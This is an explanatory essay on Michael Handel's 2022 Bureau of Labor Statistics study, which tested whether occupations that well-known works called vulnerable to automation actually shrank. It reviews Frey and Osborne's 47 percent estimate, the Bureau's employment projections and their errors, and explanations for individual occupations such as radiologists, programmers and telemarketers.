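# The 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of occupations said to be at risk from automation

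## The predictions and the employment data used to check them

In July 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts jobs and projects their growth, published Michael Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* in its journal, the *Monthly Labor Review*. Handel (2022) took 28 occupations that well-known works had described as vulnerable to robots and artificial intelligence (AI) and examined whether their employment was falling nearly as fast as those works suggested. Mostly it was not, either in the record since 1999 or in the BLS projections to 2029. The occupations that did shrink were largely ones that older computing or offshoring had already affected.

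Handel is a researcher at the Bureau, and the article is his signed research, not an official forecast. He notes in the slides for a related talk, *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, that the views are his own. He specializes in measuring job skills. His page in RePEc, an index of economics research (*Michael Jeremy Handel*), lists a survey of what Americans do at work and an assessment of O*NET, the occupational database behind the best known of the predictions he examined. He had doubts before he started the study, having cited that same prediction in *Job Skill Requirements* (2020) as an example of "the most extreme scenarios".

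Four works supplied the occupations. Two are books for general readers, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* (2014) and Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015). The third is *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. The fourth is *The Future of Employment* (2013), an academic paper by Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, which a journal published in 2017. They estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. These writers often mention an occupation only in passing, as when Ford discusses fast-food workers or Brynjolfsson and McAfee discuss tax preparers. Handel tested such examples. He did not test the probabilities that Frey and Osborne calculated for 702 occupations, although he used their 47 percent estimate as his main benchmark.

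### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

In 2013, economists mostly worked with the idea, set out ten years earlier by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as explicit steps. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had made this idea out of date. In 2004, Levy and Murnane had used turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task nobody could reduce to rules, but in 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not run into one of three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

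To find out which jobs depend on the bottlenecks, they used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation's tasks and scores the abilities it requires. They could match 702 occupations to 2010 employment figures, which left out about 3 percent of jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop in Oxford, they read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and gave each a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of the occupation's tasks if the necessary data existed. They chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They marked 37 of the 70 as automatable, according to *Behind the headline number* (2019), a critical study by the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland.

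Nine O*NET scores then stood in for the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | Job characteristics |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb sits near the bottom, packing oranges quickly in the middle, and open-heart surgery near the top.

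The next step was to fit a classifier, a statistical procedure that uses labelled cases to work out labels for new ones. Frey and Osborne's version gives each occupation a hidden score, *f*, and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 about 0.88, and a score of −2 about 0.12. They estimated *f* with a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar values on the nine scales have similar scores, but does not require the relationship to be a straight line. They tested the classifier by fitting it to half of the 70 occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, and repeated this with a hundred random splits. The classifier averaged 0.894 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, compared with 0.827 for ordinary logistic regression.

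That is a good result, but it shows only that the classifier could reproduce the labellers' opinions, and there were no outcomes to compare those opinions with. Coelli and Borland think the opinions were weak. For instance, the group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O*NET task list includes interpreting an organisation's performance and interviewing its staff. Coelli and Borland also object that Frey and Osborne chose their nine characteristics from 246 without explaining in any detail why they left out others, such as writing or complex problem-solving.

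Frey and Osborne answer that the measured characteristics help to correct mistaken labels. Their favourite example is waiters, whom the experts had labelled not automatable but the classifier put with the automatable jobs. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) took the opening of a waiterless restaurant chain as proof that the classifier was right, but one chain is weak evidence.

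Finally, Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to all 702 occupations, called those with a probability of 0.7 or more high risk and those below 0.3 low risk, and added up the 2010 jobs in each group. The high-risk group held 47 percent of employment, the medium group 19 percent and the low-risk group 33 percent. All the jobs in an occupation go into the same group, so an occupation with a million workers adds all of them to the high-risk total if its probability is 0.71 and none if it is 0.69. The method does not require a cutoff of 0.7, and lowering it to 0.3 would add the medium group and raise the 47 percent figure to 66 percent.

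### What the estimate claimed

Frey and Osborne described jobs in the high-risk group as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, because that also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and how quickly engineers solve problems whose difficulty is hard to judge in advance. They also left out cases where a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and the worker spends the time on others.

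Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline, with high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They described a first wave that would replace most workers in transport, logistics, office support and production, followed by a slowdown. It is therefore understandable that some readers took the 47 percent figure for a forecast. Handel does so in places, writing of a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47 percent in 20 years, which Frey and Osborne never made. Elsewhere he correctly describes the figure as the share of jobs susceptible to automation. Growing employment is evidence against a forecast of rapid job loss, but it doesn't show that an occupation isn't susceptible, because an occupation can grow even when machines are technically able to do its work.

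In April 2018 Osborne and Frey tried to clarify their study, writing that it "wasn't even a prediction." They said it measured how exposed existing jobs were to automation and didn't estimate the pace of automation. They pointed to farming for comparison, which employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now.

Osborne and Frey were responding to two much lower estimates, 9 percent from researchers at the University of Mannheim and 14 percent from the OECD. Both studies started from the Oxford labels but used survey answers from individual workers, so two people in the same occupation could be assigned different risks. Osborne and Frey conceded that their own method missed this variation, but they doubted that it explained the gap, since one truck driver's work is much like another's and firms can simplify tasks to suit a machine. They objected more strongly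 to the Mannheim study's use of workers' sex, education and income as inputs, because it meant that a higher-paid accountant would be rated as harder to automate than a lower-paid one.

Even critics of the word "prediction" have found it hard to avoid. Frey told the *New Statesman* that his study with Osborne was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". When the two returned to the subject in 2023, their own institution, the Oxford Martin School, wrote in *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts* that they had "predicted" that almost half of jobs were at risk.

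Frey and Osborne revisited the bottlenecks to automation in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, after language models had become able to write essays and code. The 2013 paper had rated journalists and software engineers as low risk. They changed their view of social intelligence the most, arguing that AI can potentially do any task that people can do remotely. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear, but not work that depends on meeting people in person. On creativity, they distinguished recombining existing ideas, which the models did well, from making conceptual leaps. Their view of manual work changed little. They expected robots to stay mainly in places that engineers can simplify for them, such as warehouses, because mistakes in settings like traffic can be fatal.

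They also thought generative AI would at first bring more competitors into jobs by making them easier, much as Uber did with taxi driving. Frey's research group had found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 percent when Uber entered a city. They expected the three bottlenecks to persist without major breakthroughs, partly because they believed language models might already be near their upper limit, with training data and money both running short. Models have since improved well beyond that point.

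### The Bureau's two sets of figures

Handel checked the examples against two BLS sources, both of which sort jobs by the Standard Occupational Classification. The 2000 edition groups 821 detailed occupations into about 450 broad occupations, which are grouped in turn into 96 minor groups and 23 major groups. Using a broader category than the technology affects can inflate estimates of the jobs at risk. Some estimates for self-driving trucks use a broad occupation of three million workers, which includes drivers who also sell goods. The detailed occupation, heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers, has 1.7 million workers, and even that includes cement truck drivers, who never do the long motorway runs that suit the technology best.

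Handel took his figures for 1999 to 2009 from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers that counts wage and salary jobs. He took figures for later years from the database of the Employment Projections program, which also includes the self-employed and some other groups. He used two rounds of projections, for 2008–18 and 2019–29, which cover most of the two decades after 2010. The 2008–18 file contains both the employment the Bureau projected for 2018 and the employment it later recorded, so it can also be used to test the projection method. Handel avoided the 2020–30 round because the pandemic had distorted employment in its starting year.

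The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes ten-year projections every year for more than 800 detailed occupations across about 300 industries. Its economists begin with the labour force and the economy as a whole, then estimate how much each industry will produce and how many workers it will need. They then divide each industry's jobs among occupations. According to Handel, they start from the current staffing pattern, which is each occupation's share of the industry's jobs, and change it where past trends or research on technology give them reason to. They typically adjust the share by about 10 percent in either direction for a large occupation with a settled trend, and by 20 to 30 percent for a small occupation with an unsettled one. They make adjustments as large as 50 percent only after careful thought.

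Suppose an industry has a million jobs and clerks hold 5 percent of them, or 50,000. If the economists expect software to cut the clerks' share to 4.5 percent, but growing demand to raise the industry's employment to 1.2 million, they will project 54,000 clerks. The number of clerks rises even though each unit of output takes less clerical labour, an outcome known as a scale effect. The model also assumes full employment in the target year, so it can show work moving between occupations but is not built to project mass unemployment.

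Bureau staff distinguish between technologies that work, those that firms have begun to introduce, and those that have spread, and they do not change a projection on technical feasibility alone. Frey and Osborne asked almost entirely about feasibility. They used only the 2010 employment figures from the Bureau's 2010–20 projections file. They said they set the projections aside because these assume "normal technological progress" and leave out breakthroughs. Handel interprets this as a complaint that the projections lag behind technology.

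The complaint has some merit. Past trends help to shape the projections, so a projection of gradual change is weak evidence that no sudden change is coming. Handel reviewed earlier rounds and found that the Bureau did well for 1984–95 and 1988–2000 but poorly for 1978–90, when the mix of occupations was changing fast. The employment changes between 2008 and 2018 therefore deserve more weight than the Bureau's projections for 2029.

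The two series also cover different workers, and no one can simply join them end to end. Handel's figures for adjacent years show the size of the gap, only a little of which can reflect real change between 2008 and 2009:

| Jobs, in thousands | OEWS, 2009 | Projections database, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 130,580 | 150,930 |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,551 | 1,798 |
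| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 888 | 1,498 |
| Farmworkers and agricultural equipment operators | 291 | 783 |

The OEWS leaves out self-employed workers, who include many maids, and most of agriculture. The projections database's count of maids for 2018 is more than 60 percent higher than the OEWS count for 1999, even though the occupation shrank slightly within each series. Handel compares growth rates calculated within a single series rather than counts from different series, and warns against comparing even those rates across the two series for maids and farmworkers. Revisions to the occupational classification, beginning in 2010 and again with data collected in 2019, also cause smaller breaks in the data.

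## What Handel compared and what the totals show

Handel discusses 28 occupations in his article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but his tables cover only 27 because the Bureau doesn't count radiologists separately. He used American Medical Association figures for them. The other 27 occupations are mostly large. In 2019 they accounted for 33.5 million jobs, about a fifth of US employment, and averaged 1.2 million jobs each, compared with an average of 206,000 across all 790 detailed occupations.

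Handel divided the list into two groups. The newer-technology group has ten tabulated occupations for which robotics and recent AI are the main technologies that could replace workers, including truck drivers, fast food workers, janitors, interpreters and surgeons. The mixed group has 17 that older computing had also affected, such as cashiers, tax preparers, telemarketers, programmers and travel ticket agents.

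The split matters because the four works claim that recent machines differ fundamentally from earlier ones. Websites were replacing ticket agents before machine learning had much commercial use, so a fall in the number of ticket agents is poor evidence of a new kind of automation. Handel sees no reason for more alarm than earlier computing deserved if AI simply replaces office software and the internet as the main source of labour saving, at about the same pace. He admits that the boundary between the groups is unclear, because nobody knows how much each technology has affected each job.

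For both groups, Handel gave actual growth for 1999–2009 and 2008–18 and the Bureau's projected growth for 2008–18 and 2019–29. He started the second period in 2008 rather than 2009 because the Bureau then made projections only every other year. The recession also distorted the 2008 figures less.

If the automation thesis is right, the newer-technology group should shrink sharply by 2029 and should probably have begun to shrink by 2018. It should also do worse after 2008 than the mixed group did in 1999–2009, when only older computing was a factor. The mixed group should do worst of all after 2008, since both old and new technologies would affect it. Handel cautions that slower growth in an occupation is not in itself a sign of automation, because the working-age population is growing more slowly than it used to, which holds back job growth everywhere.

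### Growth in the two groups

| Percentage change in jobs | 1999–2009, actual | 2008–18, projected | 2008–18, actual | 2019–29, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer-technology group | 10.4 | 8.7 | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| Mixed group | 7.1 | 7.1 | 2.7 | −1.8 |
| Both groups together | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| All US jobs | 10.5 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 |

Contrary to the thesis, employment in the newer-technology group grew twice as fast as total employment between 2008 and 2018, and the group's share of all jobs rose from 8.8 to 9.4 percent. The Bureau expected the group to keep growing faster than average until 2029, though by a smaller margin.

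The mixed group fits the thesis better, at least in direction. It grew more slowly after 2008 than before, fell behind total employment, and was the only group that the Bureau expected to shrink. But the projected loss of 1.8 percent in ten years is much smaller than the losses under discussion. The table's growth figure of 2.7 percent may also be a little low, because the group's individual rows add up to about 3.5 percent.

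The combined figures for 2008–18 were close, at 7.8 percent projected and 7.5 percent actual, but two sizeable errors had nearly cancelled out. The newer-technology group gained about 690,000 more jobs than the Bureau had projected, and the mixed group gained about 790,000 fewer. The Bureau also overestimated total employment in 2018 by more than five million jobs. Handel takes some confidence in the projections from the close combined figures, which is too generous given these errors.

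The figures for 1999–2009 need caution too. Handel's table starts from 118.2 million wage and salary jobs in 1999, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2000) published a total of 127.3 million. With the higher starting point, total employment grew by about 2.6 percent over the decade, not 10.5 percent. Both groups would then have grown faster than total employment, and the mixed group's later fall below the average would look more like a change for the worse than it does in Handel's table. Handel also notes in his slides that the survey's coverage changed between 2003 and 2004. The decade ended in a deep recession as well, so growth in later years looks stronger by comparison. These problems don't affect the 2008–18 figures, which come from the projections database.

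### The 47 percent benchmark

Handel bases his threshold for a steep decline on Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47 percent. An occupation that loses 27 percent of its jobs in one decade and 27 percent of the rest in the next keeps 53 percent of them (0.73 × 0.73), a loss of 47 percent over 20 years. For most of the article he uses a rounder 25 percent per decade, which comes to 44 percent over 20 years.

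His table has figures for 26 of the occupations in 2008–18 (the older files do not separate out public relations specialists). Only four of the 26 fell by 27 percent or more:

- telemarketers, by 51 percent
- computer programmers, by 41 percent
- surgeons, by 30 percent
- journalists, by 28 percent

Employment of ticket agents fell by about a fifth. Employment shrank by less than 10 percent in seven other occupations and grew in 14. For 2019–29, the Bureau projected no decline on the scale of the benchmark. The largest projected decline was 14 percent, for telemarketers.

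Handel assumed that jobs would be lost at an even pace, whereas Frey and Osborne had expected automation to come in waves. An occupation that lost 10 percent of its jobs in the first decade and 41 percent in the second would also end up with about 53 percent of its original jobs (0.90 × 0.59). The employment data stop in 2018, so they can't rule out such a late drop, and Handel had only projections for the second decade.

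In another way, the benchmark is lenient. It is a loss of about half the jobs in each high-risk occupation, but the 47 percent counts everyone in those occupations. If all of those jobs were lost, the occupations would disappear and the rest would be untouched. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Handel quotes in his slides, read the estimate in nearly this way. Frey and Osborne gave groundskeepers a probability of 0.95, and Brooks took this to mean that a million jobs would become 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. The number of landscaping and groundskeeping workers hardly changed between 2008 and 2018. Employment in most of the named occupations did not fall by as much as the benchmark, even though a literal reading of the estimate implies much larger losses.

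### How often occupations shrink that fast

An employment decline of a quarter in ten years is unusual for an occupation. Handel traced 669 occupations in the OEWS from 1999 to 2018 and calculated each one's rate of change per decade. About 15 percent of the occupations, which held 9 percent of the jobs in 1999, shrank by at least 25 percent per decade. Half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent, and 83 percent were in occupations that changed by no more than 30 percent. Twenty-one occupations lost at least half their jobs per decade, and 55 grew by at least half.

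Steep declines were also more common in small occupations. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, 13 percent of jobs were in occupations shrinking by a quarter or more per decade, compared with 5 percent among those with over 250,000 workers. This limits the effect on total employment, since the smaller half of all occupations holds only about 5 percent of US jobs.

Handel doesn't compare his results with these base rates. Of the 26 occupations that well-known authors identified as vulnerable, four, or 15 percent, declined steeply, which is about the same as the rate for occupations in general. Weighted by employment, the listed occupations had a lower rate than occupations in general, because the four held only about 3 percent of the listed jobs in 2008. The comparison is rough, because the periods and data series differ and 26 is a small number. Still, if the authors had been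 good at identifying jobs about to disappear, the occupations they listed should have done noticeably worse than average.

Handel then worked backward from the occupations that had lost the most jobs, asking what might have caused the losses. Occupations that shrank by more than 5 percent between 1999 and 2018 lost 8.5 million jobs, or 7.4 percent of the 1999 total, while the others gained more than 28 million. Occupations that shrank by more than 45 percent, roughly the benchmark rate, lost 62 percent of their jobs on average, but the 4.4 million jobs they lost were only 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999.

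The largest losses were mostly in clerical and factory work:

| Occupation | Jobs in 1999 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 520,000 | 175,000 | −66% |
| Telemarketers | 486,000 | 164,000 | −66% |
| Computer programmers | 529,000 | 230,000 | −56% |
| Sewing machine operators | 404,000 | 136,000 | −66% |
| Word processors and typists | 271,000 | 53,000 | −80% |
| Order clerks | 376,000 | 159,000 | −58% |

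Handel attributes most of these contractions to technology that was already old, along with trade and offshoring. Typists were still losing work to the personal computer of the 1980s, and sewing machine operators had been in decline for decades. The economics blog Conversable Economist highlighted this point when the article appeared. Handel's explanations are judgements based on what each occupation does, and he did not estimate how many jobs each cause had removed. It is hard to think of a better explanation for typists or switchboard operators, but the cause is less clear for programmers.

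Only two of the 27 tabulated examples, telemarketers and programmers, are among the 30 occupations with the largest losses. Frey and Osborne's probabilities match that list far better, with 29 of the 30 at high risk and only programmers, at 0.48, below that level. About 46 percent of all the occupations they rated were at high risk, so a random 30 would include around 14. The match shows that the probabilities aren't worthless just because the examples are weak. It is little evidence of forecasting skill, though, because Frey and Osborne published in 2013, when most of the period was over and typists and file clerks were already visibly disappearing.

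### Objections to the design

Handel treats "at risk" as a forecast of job loss, which Frey and Osborne had said they were not making. The best defence of this choice is in his slides, which list some of the institutions that had taken up the estimate or repeated its method, including a 2015 report by the International Labour Organization that put 56 percent of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries "at high risk of displacement due to technology over the next decade or two". The European Central Bank held a conference that discussed a possible "robocalypse". People were basing policy arguments on the assumption that the jobs would go, so it was reasonable for a labour statistician to check.

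He knew the original claim was less definite, since in the same slides he calls Frey and Osborne ambiguous about whether they meant mass unemployment or a mass movement of workers between jobs. He is no more careful in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026), where he again describes them as concluding that AI and robots might eliminate nearly half of US jobs by 2030.

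The comparison also doesn't measure whether employers had adopted the technology. Conversable Economist inferred from the growth in financial advisers and interpreters that software had made these workers more productive without replacing them. That may be true, but the employment figures would look the same if demand had grown for other reasons or if few firms had bought the software. Handel mentions slow adoption as a possible reason for the small changes. If that is the main reason, the results are a poor guide to what will happen once adoption speeds up.

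Handel reasons that when writers use a few jobs to stand for the whole workforce, it is fair to ask whether those jobs are shrinking. He describes his list as the cases most favourable to the automation thesis, but this is wrong for some of them. Frey and Osborne rated five of the 27 occupations as low risk: surgeons (0.004), lawyers (0.035), reporters (0.11), public relations specialists (0.18) and supervisors of retail sales workers (0.28). They discussed robotic surgery and legal software as examples of what machines can do, but did not conclude that surgeons or lawyers were replaceable.

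Sorting Handel's occupations by Frey and Osborne's own ratings gives this result for 2008–18:

| Rating | Occupations | Grew | Shrank | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (0.7 or more) | 14 | 8 | 6 | +8.9% |
| Medium risk | 8 | 5 | 3 | +9.3% |
| Low risk (below 0.3) | 5, one without data | 1 | 3 | −4.2% |

The complaint is therefore not enough to defend the thesis. Without the doubtful examples, the 14 high-risk occupations still grew faster than total employment, and only telemarketers fell as fast as the benchmark. Surgeons and journalists, two of the four steep decliners, were expected to be safe. The table cannot test the probabilities themselves, because it covers only 27 of the 702 occupations and they are not a random sample. The low-risk figure depends mostly on retail supervisors, who outnumber workers in the other three occupations combined.

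The results also depend on how Handel divides occupations between the two groups. He puts freight labourers in the newer-technology group and stockers and order fillers in the mixed group, although he discusses warehouse robots as the threat to both. He classes stockers and order fillers as mixed because bar codes, automated ordering and e-commerce had been changing stockers' work for years, but the same could be said of much freight handling. If freight labourers moved to the mixed group, growth in 2008–18 would fall from 13.9 to about 11 percent for the newer-technology group and rise from 2.7 to about 6 percent for the mixed group.

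The most serious problem with the totals is that a few very large occupations dominate them. Between 2008 and 2018, fast food workers gained 957,000 jobs and freight labourers gained 637,000. Together they accounted for about 86 percent of the newer-technology group's increase. The rest of the group grew by only 3.4 percent, about half the rate for all jobs. In the mixed group, customer service representatives gained 720,000 jobs, more than the whole group's net increase, so employment in the other occupations fell slightly overall.

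It would be unfair to treat the total without the three biggest gainers as the true result, since they were on the list for the same reason as the others. Ford, for example, had emphasized hamburger machines. But the total for 31 million jobs is a poor guide to the typical occupation on the list. The median occupation grew by less than 1 percent in ten years. Handel suggests treating growth far below average as a sign of trouble, though a weaker one than outright decline. Of the 26 occupations, 16 grew more slowly than total employment, and most of those 16 trailed it by at least five percentage points.

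## Individual occupations and why the predictions missed

Handel thinks writers on automation go wrong mainly by overlooking other things that change employment, such as population growth, rising sales or workers moving on to new tasks. They describe what a machine can do and assume its effect will outweigh everything else. He gives several reasons why it often doesn't. Each fits at least one occupation on his list, but his evidence is stronger for some reasons than for others.

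The table shows OEWS figures over time for ten of the occupations. The older figures come from Handel's Bureau of Labor Statistics article, and the latest come from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Wage and salary jobs, in thousands | 1999 | 2009 | May 2025 | Change, 2009–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisers | 80 | 150 | 267 | +78% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 176 | 247 | 393 | +59% |
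| Freight labourers | 2,036 | 2,136 | 2,950 | +38% |
| Lawyers | 464 | 557 | 755 | +36% |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,558 | 1,551 | 2,062 | +33% |
| Interpreters and translators | 14 | 40 | 52 | +30% |
| Customer service representatives | 1,790 | 2,196 | 2,596 | +18% |
| Journalists | 65 | 52 | 39 | −25% |
| Computer programmers | 529 | 368 | 92 | −75% |
| Telemarketers | 486 | 308 | 58 | −81% |

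Total employment in the survey grew by 19 percent between 2009, a recession year, and 2025. The survey pools three years of employers' responses, so a sudden change in firms' mix of staff shows up only gradually.

### Why employment held up

The Bureau projected that the number of freight labourers would fall by 0.8 percent between 2008 and 2018, but it rose by 27.5 percent. Handel suggests a scale effect from online shopping, in which robots made orders cheaper to handle and lower prices brought in more orders. He warns that once sales level off, further automation will cut jobs.

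He measures neither the growth in orders nor the labour that robots saved. Many people would have moved their shopping online without any robots, and in that case automation did not create the demand that offset its effect on jobs. This matters for forecasts because the shift from shops to warehouses can happen only once. Some of the new warehouse work also replaced work in shops, where the number of salespeople barely grew and the number of supervisors fell by 8 percent.

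Scale effects explain little about fast food. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that could reportedly make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself within a year. Some writers thought such machines could cut fast-food employment by a quarter to a half by about 2030. Fast-food employment grew by 29.7 percent between 2008 and 2018, most likely because few restaurants bought the machines, although Handel has no sales figures. He gives more weight to robot vacuum cleaners, sold since 2002. The number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent over 2008–18, so automating part of a job evidently need not shrink the occupation in proportion.

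Another reason is that one job title covers many kinds of work. Only about 20 percent of stockers and order fillers work in warehousing and storage, the industry that has adopted robots the most. If robots replaced half of the stockers and order fillers there, the occupation would shrink by about 10 percent. Handel's other example is truck drivers, not all of whom do long motorway runs.

Truck drivers have kept their jobs so far because autonomous trucks have not spread, rather than because the work is varied. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), written by three Bureau economists, reports that the trucks had not yet had any meaningful effect on employment. The Bureau had left the technology out of its projections in the 2010s because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay it, and that judgement has held up well. The variety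 of trucking work is a reason to expect only a partial loss of jobs if the technology does spread.

A single job can also include varied tasks, as a lawyer's does. Handel cites a 2017 study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who found that lawyers spent about 4 percent of their billed hours on document review, the only task Remus and Levy considered highly susceptible to automation. If software took over all of it and nothing else changed, firms would need about 4 percent fewer hours. The number of lawyers grew by 8.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, so ordinary growth in demand could easily have absorbed the loss.

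That 4 percent is no longer a sensible upper limit, because language models can also draft documents and do legal research. Machovec and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 44 percent of legal tasks are susceptible to automation. The estimate counts tasks rather than hours, and susceptible tasks do not translate directly into lost jobs, because lawyers may spend the time they save on trial preparation or finding clients. The Bureau projected growth of 5.2 percent for lawyers between 2023 and 2033 but only 1.2 percent for paralegals, whom it expected generative AI to affect more.

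Handel's text understates how fast employment of lawyers and paralegals grew in 1999–2009. It gives 13.0 percent for lawyers and 26.3 percent for paralegals, which are the projections for 2008–18. His tables have the correct figures, 19.9 and 40.3 percent. Growth therefore slowed more than he describes. To explain the slowdown, he points to legal outsourcing abroad and cost-cutting around the 2007–08 financial crisis.

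Handel uses financial advisers as his example of technology adding to human work. Robo-advisers, programs that manage investments automatically, appeared in the early 2000s, yet the number of human advisers rose by 30.4 percent between 2008 and 2018. Handel suggests that the programs attract people who could never have afforded an adviser. This plausibly explains why advisers didn't lose clients, but not why they gained them, since a client who uses only software gives a human adviser no work.

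The ageing population better explains the growth. Machovec and colleagues note that older people have more savings and more complicated decisions to make, and cite a 2023 survey in which only 5.9 percent of robo-adviser users were 60 or older. The Bureau raised its ten-year growth projection for advisers from 4.4 percent in the 2019–29 round to 17.1 percent in the 2023–33 round. But the OEWS count fell by 1.4 percent in the year to May 2025.

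### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better", though he said it might take ten. Katie Chockley and Ezekiel Emanuel went further that year, writing in a radiology journal that the specialty might not exist in a few years.

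The American Medical Association counted 28,444 radiologists whose main activity was patient care in 2000, and 37,068 in 2019. Their number grew by 15.0 percent per decade, compared with 16.8 percent for all physicians in patient care. Radiologists' share of physicians rose from 4.39 percent in 2000 to 4.55 percent in 2010, then fell to 4.26 percent in 2019. The decline is small, since a share of 4.4 percent in 2019 would have meant about 1,200 more radiologists.

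Nearly all of the growth in the number of radiologists came before 2013, and over the next six years the number rose by only 1.3 percent. Handel pays little attention to this timing. The slowdown began three years before Hinton's remark, so fear of AI cannot have started it. Handel names payment rules for medical imaging, the ageing population and retirements as strong influences on the demand for radiologists, but he does not estimate their effects.

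The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts radiologists separately. In May 2025 it found 26,770 of them, earning an average of $381,530 a year. The count leaves out partners in unincorporated practices, so it can't be compared with the medical association's.

Hinton's ten years ran out in November 2026, and the employment figures show no sign of the collapse his advice implied. On Hinton's separate claim about performance, Handel cites numerous papers in which AI matched or beat radiologists at interpreting images, but employment figures don't measure how much of that work software now does in hospitals. Handel explains that the jobs survived because radiologists do many other diagnostic tasks, and he expected any replacement to be gradual.

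### The occupations that shrank

Handel reports that the Bureau's researchers blame offshoring for most of the projected 9.4 percent fall in computer programmer employment in 2019–29. They were not explaining the 41 percent fall of 2008–18. Handel doesn't estimate how many jobs went abroad.

The number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from a government survey of households. AI cannot have started the decline, which began long before software could write useful code from a plain-language request.

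Much of the programmers' work may have moved to another job title, software developer. Fortune (2025) says programmers mostly write code, while software developers have broader responsibilities, including design. Handel's tables show that the number of software engineers, the title the Bureau then used for developers, grew by about 456,000 between 2008 and 2018. Programmers lost 176,000 jobs in the same period.

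The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also changed its explanation. In its notes on the 2024–34 projections, it attributes the declining share of programmers to automation and to other computer occupations taking over their tasks, and does not mention offshoring. The number of programmers fell by 16 percent from 109,870 in the year to May 2025, while the number of software developers rose by 2 percent. AI may well have contributed to the recent losses, but the decline in programmers is a poor measure of the demand for people who make software.

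For telemarketers, Handel again relies on the Bureau's researchers, who attributed the job losses mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID, which help people avoid sales calls. If the researchers are right, Frey and Osborne correctly placed telemarketers at high risk, but for the wrong reason. But telemarketing employment fell 37 percent in 1999–2009 and 51 percent in 2008–18, and Handel doesn't explain why registries and caller ID would have had a larger effect in the later period. He also says firms were using automated voice systems to replace or supplement telemarketers, so automation may have caused more of the decline than he suggests.

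Handel's explanation for the decline in journalists is the most convincing. Handel points to the internet and social media, which took readers and advertising from established news outlets. The occupation had already shrunk by 19.6 percent in 1999–2009, before news organisations made much use of software to write stories. Software can draft simple press releases as well as simple news reports, so automated writing alone would probably have hurt public relations specialists too. But their number doubled in 1999–2009 and had reached 283,000 by May 2025.

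Nobody has explained the 30 percent fall in surgeons. Handel says only that robots were probably not the cause, and he cites a review that found no clear advantage for robotic surgery over conventional surgery. So large a fall is hard to believe when the total number of doctors was growing, and some of it may reflect changes in how the Bureau classified surgeons.

The measured loss of tax preparer jobs depends on the time of year they are counted. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that software was doing the work of hundreds of thousands of tax preparers, and Handel objects that the occupation never had even 100,000 jobs. But the OEWS collects its data in May and November, so it misses February, when employment in the tax preparation industry peaks. The industry's February employment fell from 238,000 in 2009 to 167,000 in 2019, or 30 percent, while its annual average fell 14 percent. Handel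 notes that these declines only returned both figures to about their 2001 levels. Still, the 9.7 percent decline in his main table probably understates the loss of seasonal jobs.

### How accurate the projections were

Handel concludes that the record for 2008–18 gives no reason to think the projections to 2029 "systematically underestimate future job losses". His own figures for single occupations do give one. For the 26 occupations with data, the projected and actual growth rates differed by 14.7 percentage points on average. The Bureau's projection was too high for 18 of them and too low for eight. These were the largest errors:

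| Percentage change in jobs, 2008–18 | Projected | Actual | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 17.0 | −30.0 | 47.0 |
| Telemarketers | −11.1 | −50.9 | 39.8 |
| Computer programmers | −2.9 | −41.3 | 38.4 |
| Ticket agents | 8.1 | −20.5 | 28.6 |
| Freight labourers | −0.8 | 27.5 | 28.3 |
| Interpreters and translators | 22.2 | 49.4 | 27.2 |
| Journalists | −6.3 | −28.3 | 22.0 |

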